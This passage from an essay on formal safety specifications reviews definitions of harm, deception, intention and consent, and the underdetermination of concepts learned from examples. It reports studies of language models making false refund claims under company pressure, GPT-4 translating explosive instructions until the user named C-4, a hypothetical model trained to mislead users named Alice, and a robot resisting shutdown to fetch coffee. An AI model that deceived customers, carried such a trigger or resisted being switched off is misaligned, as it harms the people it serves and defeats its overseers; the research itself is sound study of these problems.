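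A machine doesn't need to share any of these judgements if people write them down. Richens and colleagues demonstrate this with a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They take the reduction in symptoms as the utility and a dose of zero as the default. A program with no concept of harm can then use a formula to calculate that a dose slightly below the most effective one cuts the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

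This works because the model has one action and one outcome. For more complicated cases, Richens and colleagues suggest using neural networks. To measure how much multiple sclerosis has harmed a patient, for example, one network could generate a scan of her brain as it would look without the disease, and another could estimate her quality of life from that scan and from her real one. The handwritten formula would still define harm, but its result would depend on whether the first network had learned what doctors mean by a healthy brain, so the method would again rely on the shared-concepts assumption.

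A further obstacle is that deciding whether an event caused harm is intractable in general, as Beckers and colleagues prove, and probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. They expect most practical models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even their drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

### How wide should "harm" be?

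Neither definition specifies which kinds of outcome count. If O records only physical injuries, a chatbot that makes its users miserable harms nobody under either definition. Researchers at the University of York have examined how broad the concept of harm should be.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the usual definition in safety engineering, which covers harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that in discussions of AI, "safety" has expanded to include new kinds of problem, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and also milder ones, such as low mood and compulsive use of social media. They don't say whether this is progress overall. A broader concept can reveal neglected risks and force developers to state which harms they have considered, but it has also contributed to conflict within the field.

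*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding psychological harm to the traditional list but leaving out systemic harm, because systemic harm poses intractable practical problems for current safety methods. This limitation of the methods doesn't show that systemic harm matters less. A proof that covers only the harms engineers can model may still be useful, as long as its readers know what it omits.

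Psychological harm would be difficult to include in a formal guarantee because the world model would need to predict how people react to what they read, and how they would have felt if they hadn't read it. If people later come to use "harm" more broadly, an old theorem that a system causes no harm will still be valid, but readers may think it rules out kinds of harm that its definition didn't include.

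### Is a complete specification impossible?

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no specification can capture harm completely. In the argument, the entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about whether a case is truly harmful before consulting the specification, I. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that if harm is "external" to the specification, then I(O;I) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

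By definition, however,

**H(O) − I(O;I) = H(O|I)**

where H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the specification's verdict. It is zero exactly when the specification determines which cases are harmful. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that no specification does so. Young's proof sketch supports this by asserting that O, being external, contains information that is not in I, which is the same claim in other words.

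Something can be external to a system in the ordinary sense even when H(O|I) is zero. For example, a government's list of banned chemicals is external to a laboratory robot's software, but H(O|I) is zero once an engineer copies the whole list into the software. Harm may well be different, because nobody has a complete list to copy, but showing this would take a separate argument that information theory doesn't provide.

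Young also argues that H(O) is greater than zero because people attach different meanings to "harm", and infers that I(O;I) must be smaller than H(O). But H(O) is greater than zero whenever some cases are harmful and others aren't, even if everyone agrees which are which and the specification classifies them all correctly.

A safety guarantee doesn't require a complete specification. Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, with lower values meaning more danger. Suppose that 243 of 1,000 possible plans are harmful, so H(O), the uncertainty about whether a plan is harmful, is about 0.8 bits. A cautious verifier passes 300 harmless plans and rejects the other 700, including all the harmful ones. About 0.65 bits of uncertainty remain after its verdict, because most of the rejected plans were harmless too, so the ratio is below 0.2. The system counts as dangerous by Young's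 measure even though it never passes a harmful plan.

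## Defining deception, intention and consent

A definition of harm doesn't need to refer to the mind of whatever caused it, since even a falling rock can harm somebody, but a definition of deception does. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can only have store credit for an opened package, although the shop's policy entitles her to her money back. The chatbot may have lied or misread the policy. Its words and their effect on her are the same in both cases, so a predicate for deception has to depend on what the chatbot took to be true and what it was aiming at, which the messages don't show.

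Philosophers commonly define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the hearer to accept as true. A true but misleading remark can also deceive. Unlike lying, deception requires the hearer to have a false belief.

### A game of bluff

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors defined deception mathematically in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restated the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) and applied it to a small war game. The game is a structural causal model, like those used to define harm, in which some variables represent the players' decisions and others represent their payoffs.

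The first player, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, but the second player, T, doesn't. S either defends or retreats. T sees this and decides whether to attack. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

Suppose S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. Neither can gain by changing policy if the other doesn't. A weak S would get 1 point for retreating, since T would attack, but gets 2 for defending. T can't do better than to leave a defender alone, because nine out of ten defenders are strong.

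T *believes* a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. In a round where S is weak, T holds back, as it would if it saw that S was strong. T would attack if it saw that S was weak. So T falsely believes that S is strong.

S *intends* to cause an outcome if S would do at least as well with some other policy once that outcome was guaranteed. Here the other policy is the honest one, retreating when weak. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so a weak S defends in order to prevent an attack.

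S *deceives* T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T falsely believes the proposition.
3. S does not believe it.

The third condition requires only that S not believe that it is strong. S meets this condition because it defends whether it is strong or weak, and so on this definition has no belief about its own strength. A salesman who says that a car has never been in a crash, without having any idea whether it has, can therefore deceive a buyer. That seems right, and it means that a verifier doesn't have to establish what the deceiver believes.

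Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks these conditions in every possible setting of the game. During training, it rejects any deceptive policy and keeps the best honest one found so far. They compared this checker with an older method that prevents S from learning to influence T in any way. Both produced the honest policy in the war game. In a second game, S could earn points only by telling T which number to bet on. S learned nothing with the older method, but training with the checker still produced the best honest policy.

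So a machine can verify non-deception in a small enough world without having a concept of deception, because people supplied the proposition, the payoffs, T's policy and an honest policy to start from. But this verifier can't check outputs one at a time, as the warehouse verifier did, because whether a defence is deceptive depends on what S would have done if T had been certain not to attack. The proof must therefore cover the AI's behaviour in situations that never arise, though it still doesn't need to cover the AI's internals.

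### What an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) developed the account of intention further. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. Means count as intended too. If a robot has to resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to resist, because it would not do so if it were certain to stay on.

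In the formal version, an agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes Y if, for some alternative policy π̂,

**E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]**

where U is the agent's utility. Y must also be as small as possible, both in the outcomes it includes and in the circumstances in which it fixes them, so that side effects such as the loss of Alice's car stay out. In the war game, always defending earns S 2.9 points on average and honesty earns 2.8. With no attack guaranteed when S is weak, honesty earns 3, so the inequality holds. Nothing has to be fixed when S is strong, so relative to the honest policy S intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak.

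This definition would be a poor basis for a rule against harm. The rule "Never intentionally harm anyone" would permit Bob's fire, because under this definition he foresaw the damage but did not intend it. A specification should refer to intention only when the concept being specified requires it, as deception does.

The formula uses the agent's own model of the world and its own utilities, which nobody can read off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed in the real environment. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policy only for a strictly higher utility.

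They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

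Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. They point out that the test assumes the observer and the AI share a causal model of the situation. This is the shared-concepts assumption again, now applied to the governed AI. The experimenter meant to change only what the user knew, but may have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the request.

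### Finding a belief by asking questions

These definitions require the AI to have something that plays the role of a belief and something that plays the role of an aim, both stable enough to explain its behaviour across many situations, but they don't require consciousness or anything that feels like believing. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the belief requirement in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was, such as a patient having the disease, and the others about decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

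Smolin and Wilder represent the belief as a single hidden number between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the more likely the model is to choose the action that would be right if the disease were present. They estimated this number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking for a probability worked nearly as well as using all the other answers. Weaker models were much less consistent.

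This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how capable models answer such questions. But the belief depends on the model's reasoning in a given conversation as well as on its weights. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences between their chains of reasoning. A belief measured in one conversation may therefore be absent from the next.

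*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to a test of deception. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 customer-service cases, including refund disputes like the one above. In 64 of them, the customer is owed something. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the benchmark scores the case only if the answer is right. The model then deals with the customer under private pressure to protect the company's money, though nobody tells it to lie. Across 18 models and more than 18,000 dialogues, some models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others made them in several kinds of business.

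The neutral question makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, especially as the model can look up the policy and the customer's record during the dialogue. A control without the pressure shows how often the model makes false claims anyway. A test of intention in Ward and colleagues' sense would also tell the model that the customer had already accepted store credit. If the model then described the policy correctly, the false claim had been a means of getting her to accept. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, also compared statements made under pressure with answers to neutral questions, but it built the intent to mislead into the examples and did not check for it.

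Other attempts to measure intention show how easily a proxy can replace it. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom and asked whether a message could get from one person to another. In half the puzzles, a link was missing. If a model made more mistakes on one kind of puzzle than on the other, they counted the imbalance as a sign of deceptive intention. If it answered a long puzzle wrongly but a shorter one about the same missing link correctly, they took the correct answer as its real belief. They accept that neither measure alone proves deception, but consider the two together strong evidence. They may be too confident, because a model that loses track of long chains and assumes they are complete would score highly on both measures without trying to make anyone believe anything.

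*DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral and tempting versions of 1,532 tasks and found that temptation increased deception even in models that rarely deceived without it. A low rate of deception in neutral conditions therefore cannot replace the bound ε.

### Behaviour or internals?

Some researchers want stronger evidence than behaviour before they call a system deceptive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires that the system mislead someone while internally representing the facts accurately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

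Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the worry with a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it will trade on insider information, the other whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and conceal the fact. The machine did not choose concealment because of its effect on anyone, even though the output looks like deceit. The behavioural definition correctly classifies this as not deceptive without requiring an inspection of the machine's internals, because the coins land the same way whatever outcome one guarantees.

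Reflexes that mislead are harder to distinguish from intentional deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, only because whining has led to playing in the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. One can tell the dog from the poker player by checking whether the behaviour changes when the audience is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues argue that this test is hard to apply to language models, since a new prompt may change what the model believes or lead it to play a character.

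One example is a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. It would probably give them even if Alice already believed the falsehood or was certain to ignore the answer. If so, it has no intention to deceive in the behavioural sense, and a rule against deception permits the answers even though they mislead her. A test of the model's internals might well find no intention either, because the model may have no internal aim to deceive.

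The behavioural reading has a clear advantage for a guarantee because its conditions concern only decisions and how they would change. A verifier can check them for a twenty-line bluffing program without assuming that the program has anything like a human mind. The reading even applies to a thermostat, which "intends" to warm the room because it stops heating a room that is already warm. But nobody can check how a large language model would respond to every possible change. The internal reading has the same problem, and it also requires someone to show that a particular pattern of activity is the belief that the customer is owed a refund. Still, evidence about the internals could help people predict what the system will do in situations they haven't tested.

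### The speaker or the listener

An engineer can avoid most of these questions by writing the specification about the listener instead of the speaker. The rule "the chatbot never asserts what it believes to be false" would become "no customer has a false belief about her refund after the conversation". Ordinary cases can break one of these rules without breaking the other. An honest mistake breaks only the second, as does an estate agent's true statement that nobody has complained about the heating in a house that has stood empty for years. A lie that the customer sees through breaks only the first.

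If the listener-side rule holds, nobody has deceived the customer about her refund in Ward's sense, which requires her to have a false belief. The rule is stricter than necessary, since it also forbids innocent errors and obliges the chatbot to correct mistaken beliefs she already had. But applying it requires no facts about the chatbot's beliefs or aims, and it protects Alice.

The cost falls on the world model, which now has to predict what people will believe. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, developed a measure of this kind. They list the relevant facts as a vector φ of ones and zeros, represent the listener's beliefs as a vector b of probabilities, and calculate

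**R = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n**

where b₀ and bₙ are the beliefs before and after the speaker's n messages, and the bars mean the sum of the differences. R is positive if the conversation has moved the listener further from the truth. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with this measure. The correlation was 0.67 when a language model simply judged whether each message was deceptive.

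The measure would need a small change before it could serve in a specification. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a house has a garage and a 50 per cent chance that the street is quiet. The seller tells her truthfully that the street is quiet and falsely that there is a garage, and she becomes 90 per cent sure of each. The true statement offsets the false one, so her total error is 1 both before and after, and R is zero. A safety rule should therefore limit the error on each fact separately.

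A more serious problem is that Abdulhai and colleagues used a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs. If the verifier did the same, the guarantee would depend on whether the model's estimates matched what customers actually believed. For some purposes, people can avoid this dependence by fixing the wording themselves. A shop could calculate each customer's refund entitlement from her record, display the result in fixed wording, and stop the chatbot from saying anything else about refunds. Proving that the display matches the record doesn't require a model of anyone's beliefs. The bridge principle is that a customer who reads the display understands it, which is plausible for one sentence about a refund but not for a long conversation about her health.

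### Consent

A punch that would be assault in the street is allowed in a boxing match because the boxers have consented, so a rule that describes only the punch can't distinguish the two cases. According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), valid consent in medical ethics usually requires that the person is capable of making the decision, has adequate information, and chooses voluntarily. This standard is fairly modern; ancient Greek doctors were advised to conceal most things from their patients.

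Suppose the warehouse owner wants the robot to save time by passing within a metre of workers who agree to it. Each worker answers yes or no on a tablet, and the specification is □(distance(x) < 1 m → yes(x)). This is easy to verify, and computer scientists have formalised much more elaborate consent rules. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) uses description logic, a restricted language for stating facts about categories and relations, to record when people gave or withdrew consent and when somebody collected or accessed their data. A program can then check each access against this record.

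*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) describes a philosophical dispute over what consent is. On one view, consent is a mental act, so a recorded "yes" is only evidence of it, and a worker who presses the wrong button has not consented. On the other, consent is an act of communication that gives someone else permission, so the recorded "yes" is the consent itself. The second view suits engineers better, but it still needs an account of mistakes, and the three conditions still apply. For example, a worker who says yes because her supervisor is standing behind her has communicated clearly but has not consented freely.

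Data-protection law is meant to make the conditions for consent checkable. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) turns them into a rubric. A company must state who is collecting the data, what kind and for what purpose. People must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Most of these requirements concern the company's procedures, so an auditor can check them without knowing anything about a particular user.

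But people don't always understand what they are told. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that informed consent requires a person to take the information in, and *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (2025) warns that longer forms can overwhelm readers. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) cites evidence that the design of a consent screen significantly affects how many people accept. It also criticises Amazon's Alexa voice assistant for giving users eight seconds to respond to a spoken request. An AI may find ways to get a "yes" from people who have not understood the question if it chooses the wording and timing and its task is easier when more people agree.

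To check the conditions themselves, the world model would need variables like these:

| Condition | What the model must contain about the worker | What a system can easily record |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Whether she can understand and weigh this decision at this moment | Her age; an assessor's judgement |
| Information | What she believes about the robot's speed, its brakes and the risk | The text she saw; her answers to a short test |
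| Voluntariness | What would happen to her if she refused, and what she thinks would happen | The company's written policy on refusals |
| Continuing agreement | Whether she still agrees as the robot approaches | The latest entry on the tablet |

The second row includes the listener-side problem, since a worker with a false belief about the brakes hasn't given informed consent, even if nobody meant to mislead her. The third row, like the definitions of harm, needs a counterfactual: what would happen if she refused. It also needs what she believes would happen, since she may agree because she expects to lose shifts if she refuses, even if the company would never take them away.

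A cautious engineer could require every item in the right-hand column before the robot comes close. A machine could check these items without the concept of consent, but the rule would exclude many workers who had freely agreed. The robot could still approach a worker who was afraid to refuse. The engineer might try to protect her by hiding the workers' answers from their supervisor, but the supervisor could soon infer them by watching which workers the robot avoided.

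## Why examples do not settle which concept was meant

Suppose the engineer can't define a safe situation, but she and her colleagues can recognize one. She could teach the concept to a machine by showing it cases that people have labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and use what it learns as a predicate in the specification. But any finite set of labelled cases fits many concepts, which can all classify those cases correctly and still differ on other cases. This is called *underdetermination*.

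### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best-known argument of this kind in 1955. For a future date t, an object is *grue* if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All those examinations took place before t, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
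3. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green".
4. But the two statements make different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines until after t. One implies that they are green, the other that they are blue.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He defined a second word, *bleen*, by swapping the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for her the definition of "green" would mention a date.

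Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is *entrenched*, meaning that they have long used it to classify things and make predictions. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), this may be a historical accident. Green things look alike to us because our ancestors benefited from recognising them, and a neural network has no such ancestors. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) proposes that the statements that deserve to guide predictions are scientists' best current models. This proposal also relies on human practice, which a machine doesn't automatically share.

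### Plus and quus

Goodman's argument is about which concept the evidence supports. Saul Kripke, in a book about Wittgenstein, raised the further question of whether the teacher meant one concept rather than another in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* outlines his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125.
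2. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the same result as plus if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5.
3. All your past sums fit both functions, so they can't refute the sceptic.
4. If no other fact about you refutes her either, then nothing made it true that you meant plus.

You might reply that you were following a rule, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "counting". You might also say that you were always disposed to answer 125. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) explains one of Kripke's objections to this, which is that your dispositions are finite, while there are infinitely many truths about how you ought to use "plus". People are also disposed to make mistakes, and those mistakes are not part of what they mean.

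Kripke did not endorse the argument, and one can reject its conclusion and still take a practical warning from it. Annotators who have labelled thousands of pictures "person" or "not person" may never have considered how to label an arm reaching through a shelf. If nothing they have said or thought settles that case, the machine cannot learn the answer from them, and somebody has to decide it.

### Counting the concepts

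Underdetermination is easy to count in a small example. Suppose a machine represents each situation by four yes-or-no features: whether a person is within a metre of the robot, whether the robot is moving fast, whether it is carrying a load, and whether the lights are on. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible situations. For this machine, a concept of safety is any way of sorting the 16 into safe and unsafe, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts.

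Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts. After ten of the sixteen situations are labelled, 2⁶ = 64 concepts are left, one for each way of sorting the other six. Each of those six is safe under 32 of these concepts and unsafe under the other 32. So the ten labels give the machine no information about the situations it hasn't seen, however similar they look to us.

More data does not change this. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible situations, and labelling a million of them would still leave 48,576 unlabelled. To generalise at all, the machine has to favour some of the concepts that fit the labels over others. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

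### Considering only some rules

One possible assumption is that the concept has a particular form. Suppose the machine considers only rules that forbid a situation when it meets every condition on a single list, such as "person near, robot fast". The list can require a yes for a feature, require a no, or leave the feature out, so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules. Four labels can now be enough:

| Person near | Fast | Loaded | Lights on | Label |
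|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | unsafe |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | unsafe |
| no | yes | no | yes | safe |
| yes | no | no | yes | safe |

The two unsafe cases show that the load and the lights make no difference, and the two safe ones show that nearness and speed are both required for a case to be unsafe. Only "person near, robot fast" fits all four labels. Without the restriction, 4,096 concepts would fit them.

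But perhaps the engineer also thinks it unsafe to drive fast in the dark, even when nobody is within a metre, because the robot may not detect someone in time. All four labels are correct by her standards, but her concept needs two lists, so it isn't among the 81 rules. The machine will choose the wrong rule and let the robot drive fast in the dark.

A cautious machine could avoid choosing between the surviving concepts by permitting only what all of them permit. With no restriction on the concepts, it would permit only the situations that people have already labelled safe, because half of the surviving concepts forbid any given unlabelled situation. With the restriction, it can permit more. After the first three labels in the table, the rules "person near, robot fast" and "person near" both survive. Both permit all eight situations in which nobody is near, so the machine can permit all eight,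 although it has seen only one of them. The rules disagree about a slow robot near a person, so the machine will wait for more evidence before permitting that.

This method never permits anything unsafe if the right rule is among the 81. Otherwise, caution may not help, because driving fast in the dark is one of those eight situations.

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) applies the same test to robots. A state counts as guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every set of parameters that fits the demonstrations.

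Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, worked out how far such caution can go for one class of constraints. They assume that being safe means keeping certain weighted sums of known features below certain limits, with the weights and limits unknown. If two drivers both stay within the limits, so does any mixture of their behaviour. For example, if one safe driver averages 50 km/h with a 30-metre gap to the car in front, and another averages 30 km/h with a 10-metre gap, then a half-and-half mixture, averaging 40 km/h and 20 metres, is also safe.

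A driver who averages 30 km/h with a gap of 30 metres looks safer than either demonstrator, but the method doesn't permit her behaviour because the data don't rule out a limit she would break, such as one against holding up traffic. Lindner and colleagues prove that mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours are the largest set that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The guarantee applies to expected totals, so a single trip may still go badly.

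### Preferring simple rules

Another option is to consider every rule and choose the simplest that fits. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, do this for temporal logic, the notation in which "never collide" is □¬collision. Their program takes a set of acceptable traces and a set of unacceptable ones. It looks for a formula of size 1 that separates the two sets, then size 2, and so on, and returns the first it finds. Without the preference for small formulas the task would be trivial, because one can always write a long formula that lists the differences between the good traces and the bad ones, but such a formula would be of little use for new traces.

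The smallest formula may still be the wrong one. Suppose the robot is never fast and never near anyone in the only acceptable trace, and is briefly both at once in the only unacceptable one. Then □¬fast and □¬near both fit the examples and are smaller than the intended rule, □¬(fast ∧ near). Neider and Gavran point out that several different formulas can tie for smallest, and their program can list more that fit. People can at least read the candidate formulas, which they can't do with a neural network.

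*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) extends the approach to whole contracts, which state what a system may assume about its surroundings and what it must then guarantee. In the warehouse, the program might have to infer whether the robot may rely on people to keep out of its way. Mitsch and colleagues had to settle the same question of responsibility before they could prove anything.

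Adding more traces helps only up to a point. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) proves that most fragments of temporal logic, including any with "and", "or" and "not", contain rules that no finite set of finite traces can single out. "Never collide" is an example. If n is greater than the length of the longest labelled trace, "do not collide in the first n steps" fits all the same labels, with n playing the role of the date in grue.

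One of the paper's two remedies is to label patterns that stand for infinitely many traces. Two patterns are enough for the rule about being fast and near: every trace with a moment when both are true is unacceptable, and every other trace is acceptable. But writing these patterns is practically the same as writing the rule.

The other remedy is to choose examples for a particular learner. Suppose the learner goes through a fixed list of formulas and returns the first one that fits the examples. The teacher then needs only one trace to eliminate each wrong formula that comes before hers, so a finite number of traces is enough. This works for all of temporal logic, but the teacher has to know the order of the list.

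Shared concepts matter here too, because the order depends on the language in which the machine describes the world. Call a robot *fow* if it is fast with the lights on or slow with the lights off. A machine with the feature "fow" instead of "fast" can still describe all 16 situations. If every labelled case comes from the day shift, when the lights are on, "unsafe when fast" and "unsafe when fow" fit equally well. The first rule is shorter for a machine with "fast", but the second is shorter for a machine with "fow", which would have to describe "fast" as "fow with the lights on, or not fow with the lights off". At night, the machine with "fow" will forbid the robot to drive slowly and let it drive fast.

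*Solomonoff induction* tries to make simplicity objective. It favours sequences that a short program can produce on a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so the lengths of the shortest programs for a sequence on two given computers differ by at most a constant. Sterkenburg warns that this constant is "not innocuous". The difference per symbol approaches zero as a sequence grows if the two computers are chosen in advance, but it can be as large as one likes if they are chosen after the sequence.

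A set of labels is a fairly short sequence, so the simplest rule that fits it can depend on the machine's basic vocabulary. That rule will be the one people meant only if the vocabulary is enough like theirs. Choosing the simplest rule therefore still assumes something shared with people, but it is now the language in which the machine looks for the concept of safety rather than the concept itself.

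### Asking further questions

The machine could also ask about cases on which the surviving concepts disagree. To find the right one of 81 rules, it may need seven or more answers, since six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64 possibilities. The four labels in the table were enough only because the engineer already knew the rule and chose the cases well.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that asks about features the teaching left unclear. A robot taught only during the day shift, for example, could ask about darkness. The method assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of features and that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so it would never ask about something missing from the list. In the experiments of *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), how precisely a machine could identify people's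 preferences depended on the layout of the environment where they gave feedback rather than on the amount of feedback.

### Learning from behaviour

Labeling takes time, so engineers also try to learn from what people do. They often infer a *reward function*, which gives higher numbers to steps people like better. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this as a source of specifications but warn that several reward functions usually fit the data, even when the data is infinite.

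Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculated exactly how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data. A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best but very little about how much better they are. One who makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often, reveals more. Even then, two ambiguities remain:

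- Somebody could add a bonus for entering a place and an equivalent penalty for leaving it.
- Somebody could change the rewards for the different results of an action, as long as their average stayed the same.

People can also compare two courses of events and say which is better. This removes the second ambiguity, and comparing short fragments removes the first as well. The method works best if people sometimes make mistakes, because how often they do shows how close the two options are in value. But the machine needs the formula that relates mistakes to closeness, which is an assumption about human psychology.

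As long as the environment stays the same, most of the ambiguity is harmless, because the reward functions that fit the examples usually recommend the same behaviour. It becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose the robot can take a ramp where its wheels slip one time in ten on dry days. People's reward is 0 when the wheels grip and −10 when they slip, so taking the ramp is worth −1 on average. A reward of −2 for gripping and +8 for slipping also averages −1, so demonstrations on dry days can't distinguish the two. On wet days the wheels slip half the time. The ramp is then worth −5 under people's reward and +3 under the other, so a robot that has learned the wrong reward will seek out the ramp.

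Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When an action has different consequences in the new environment, the demonstrations place no constraint on its average reward there.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning a safety constraint directly leads to a similar problem. The warehouse robot needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. If it is heading for a pillar half a metre away at that speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. A skilled driver avoids such states as carefully as collisions, so safe demonstrations can't show whether the rule was meant to forbid only collisions or these states too. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the usual learning method recovers the larger set, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable.

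The set of states from which a robot can avoid a collision depends on its brakes. A robot with half the braking power of the original needs 2 metres to stop, but the rule learned on the original robot will let it travel at full speed 1.5 metres from the pillar. With the handwritten rule "never collide", the verifier could redo the calculation for the new brakes, but the learned rule includes the old robot's braking power in its definition of safety.

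The newest methods infer more from safe demonstrations by assuming more about the people who give them. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that first learns how the robot moves, then looks for paths close to the expert's that would have earned a higher reward. Because the expert didn't take these paths, the method treats them as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulations, it produced safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, and it needed no unsafe examples.

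The main version assumes that the reward is known and that no small change would have improved the expert's path without breaking a rule. If the expert takes a detour out of habit, the robot learns a rule that doesn't exist and wastes time following it. If she never has a reason to stop in front of the fire exit, the robot may not learn to keep the exit clear.

### Learners with human habits

The strongest reply to this argument is that people learn concepts from examples every day. Children learn "green" without ever considering "grue", and two people who see the same examples usually infer the same concept because they generalize in similar ways. A machine that generalized as people do would also pick the right concept, even though thousands of others fit the examples.

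A machine could plausibly acquire human concepts by learning from human language. English has a short word for "fast" and none for "fow", so a machine that prefers rules with short English descriptions will tend to generalise as English speakers do. Goodman thought that past use makes a concept entrenched, and language is a record of that use. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) and *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) both pursue this idea. The 2023 paper, which describes natural language as "a vast reservoir of human concepts", found that a language model was not good at inferring rules on its own and did better as part of a system that weighs rules stated in English. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about their performance on their own may be out of date.

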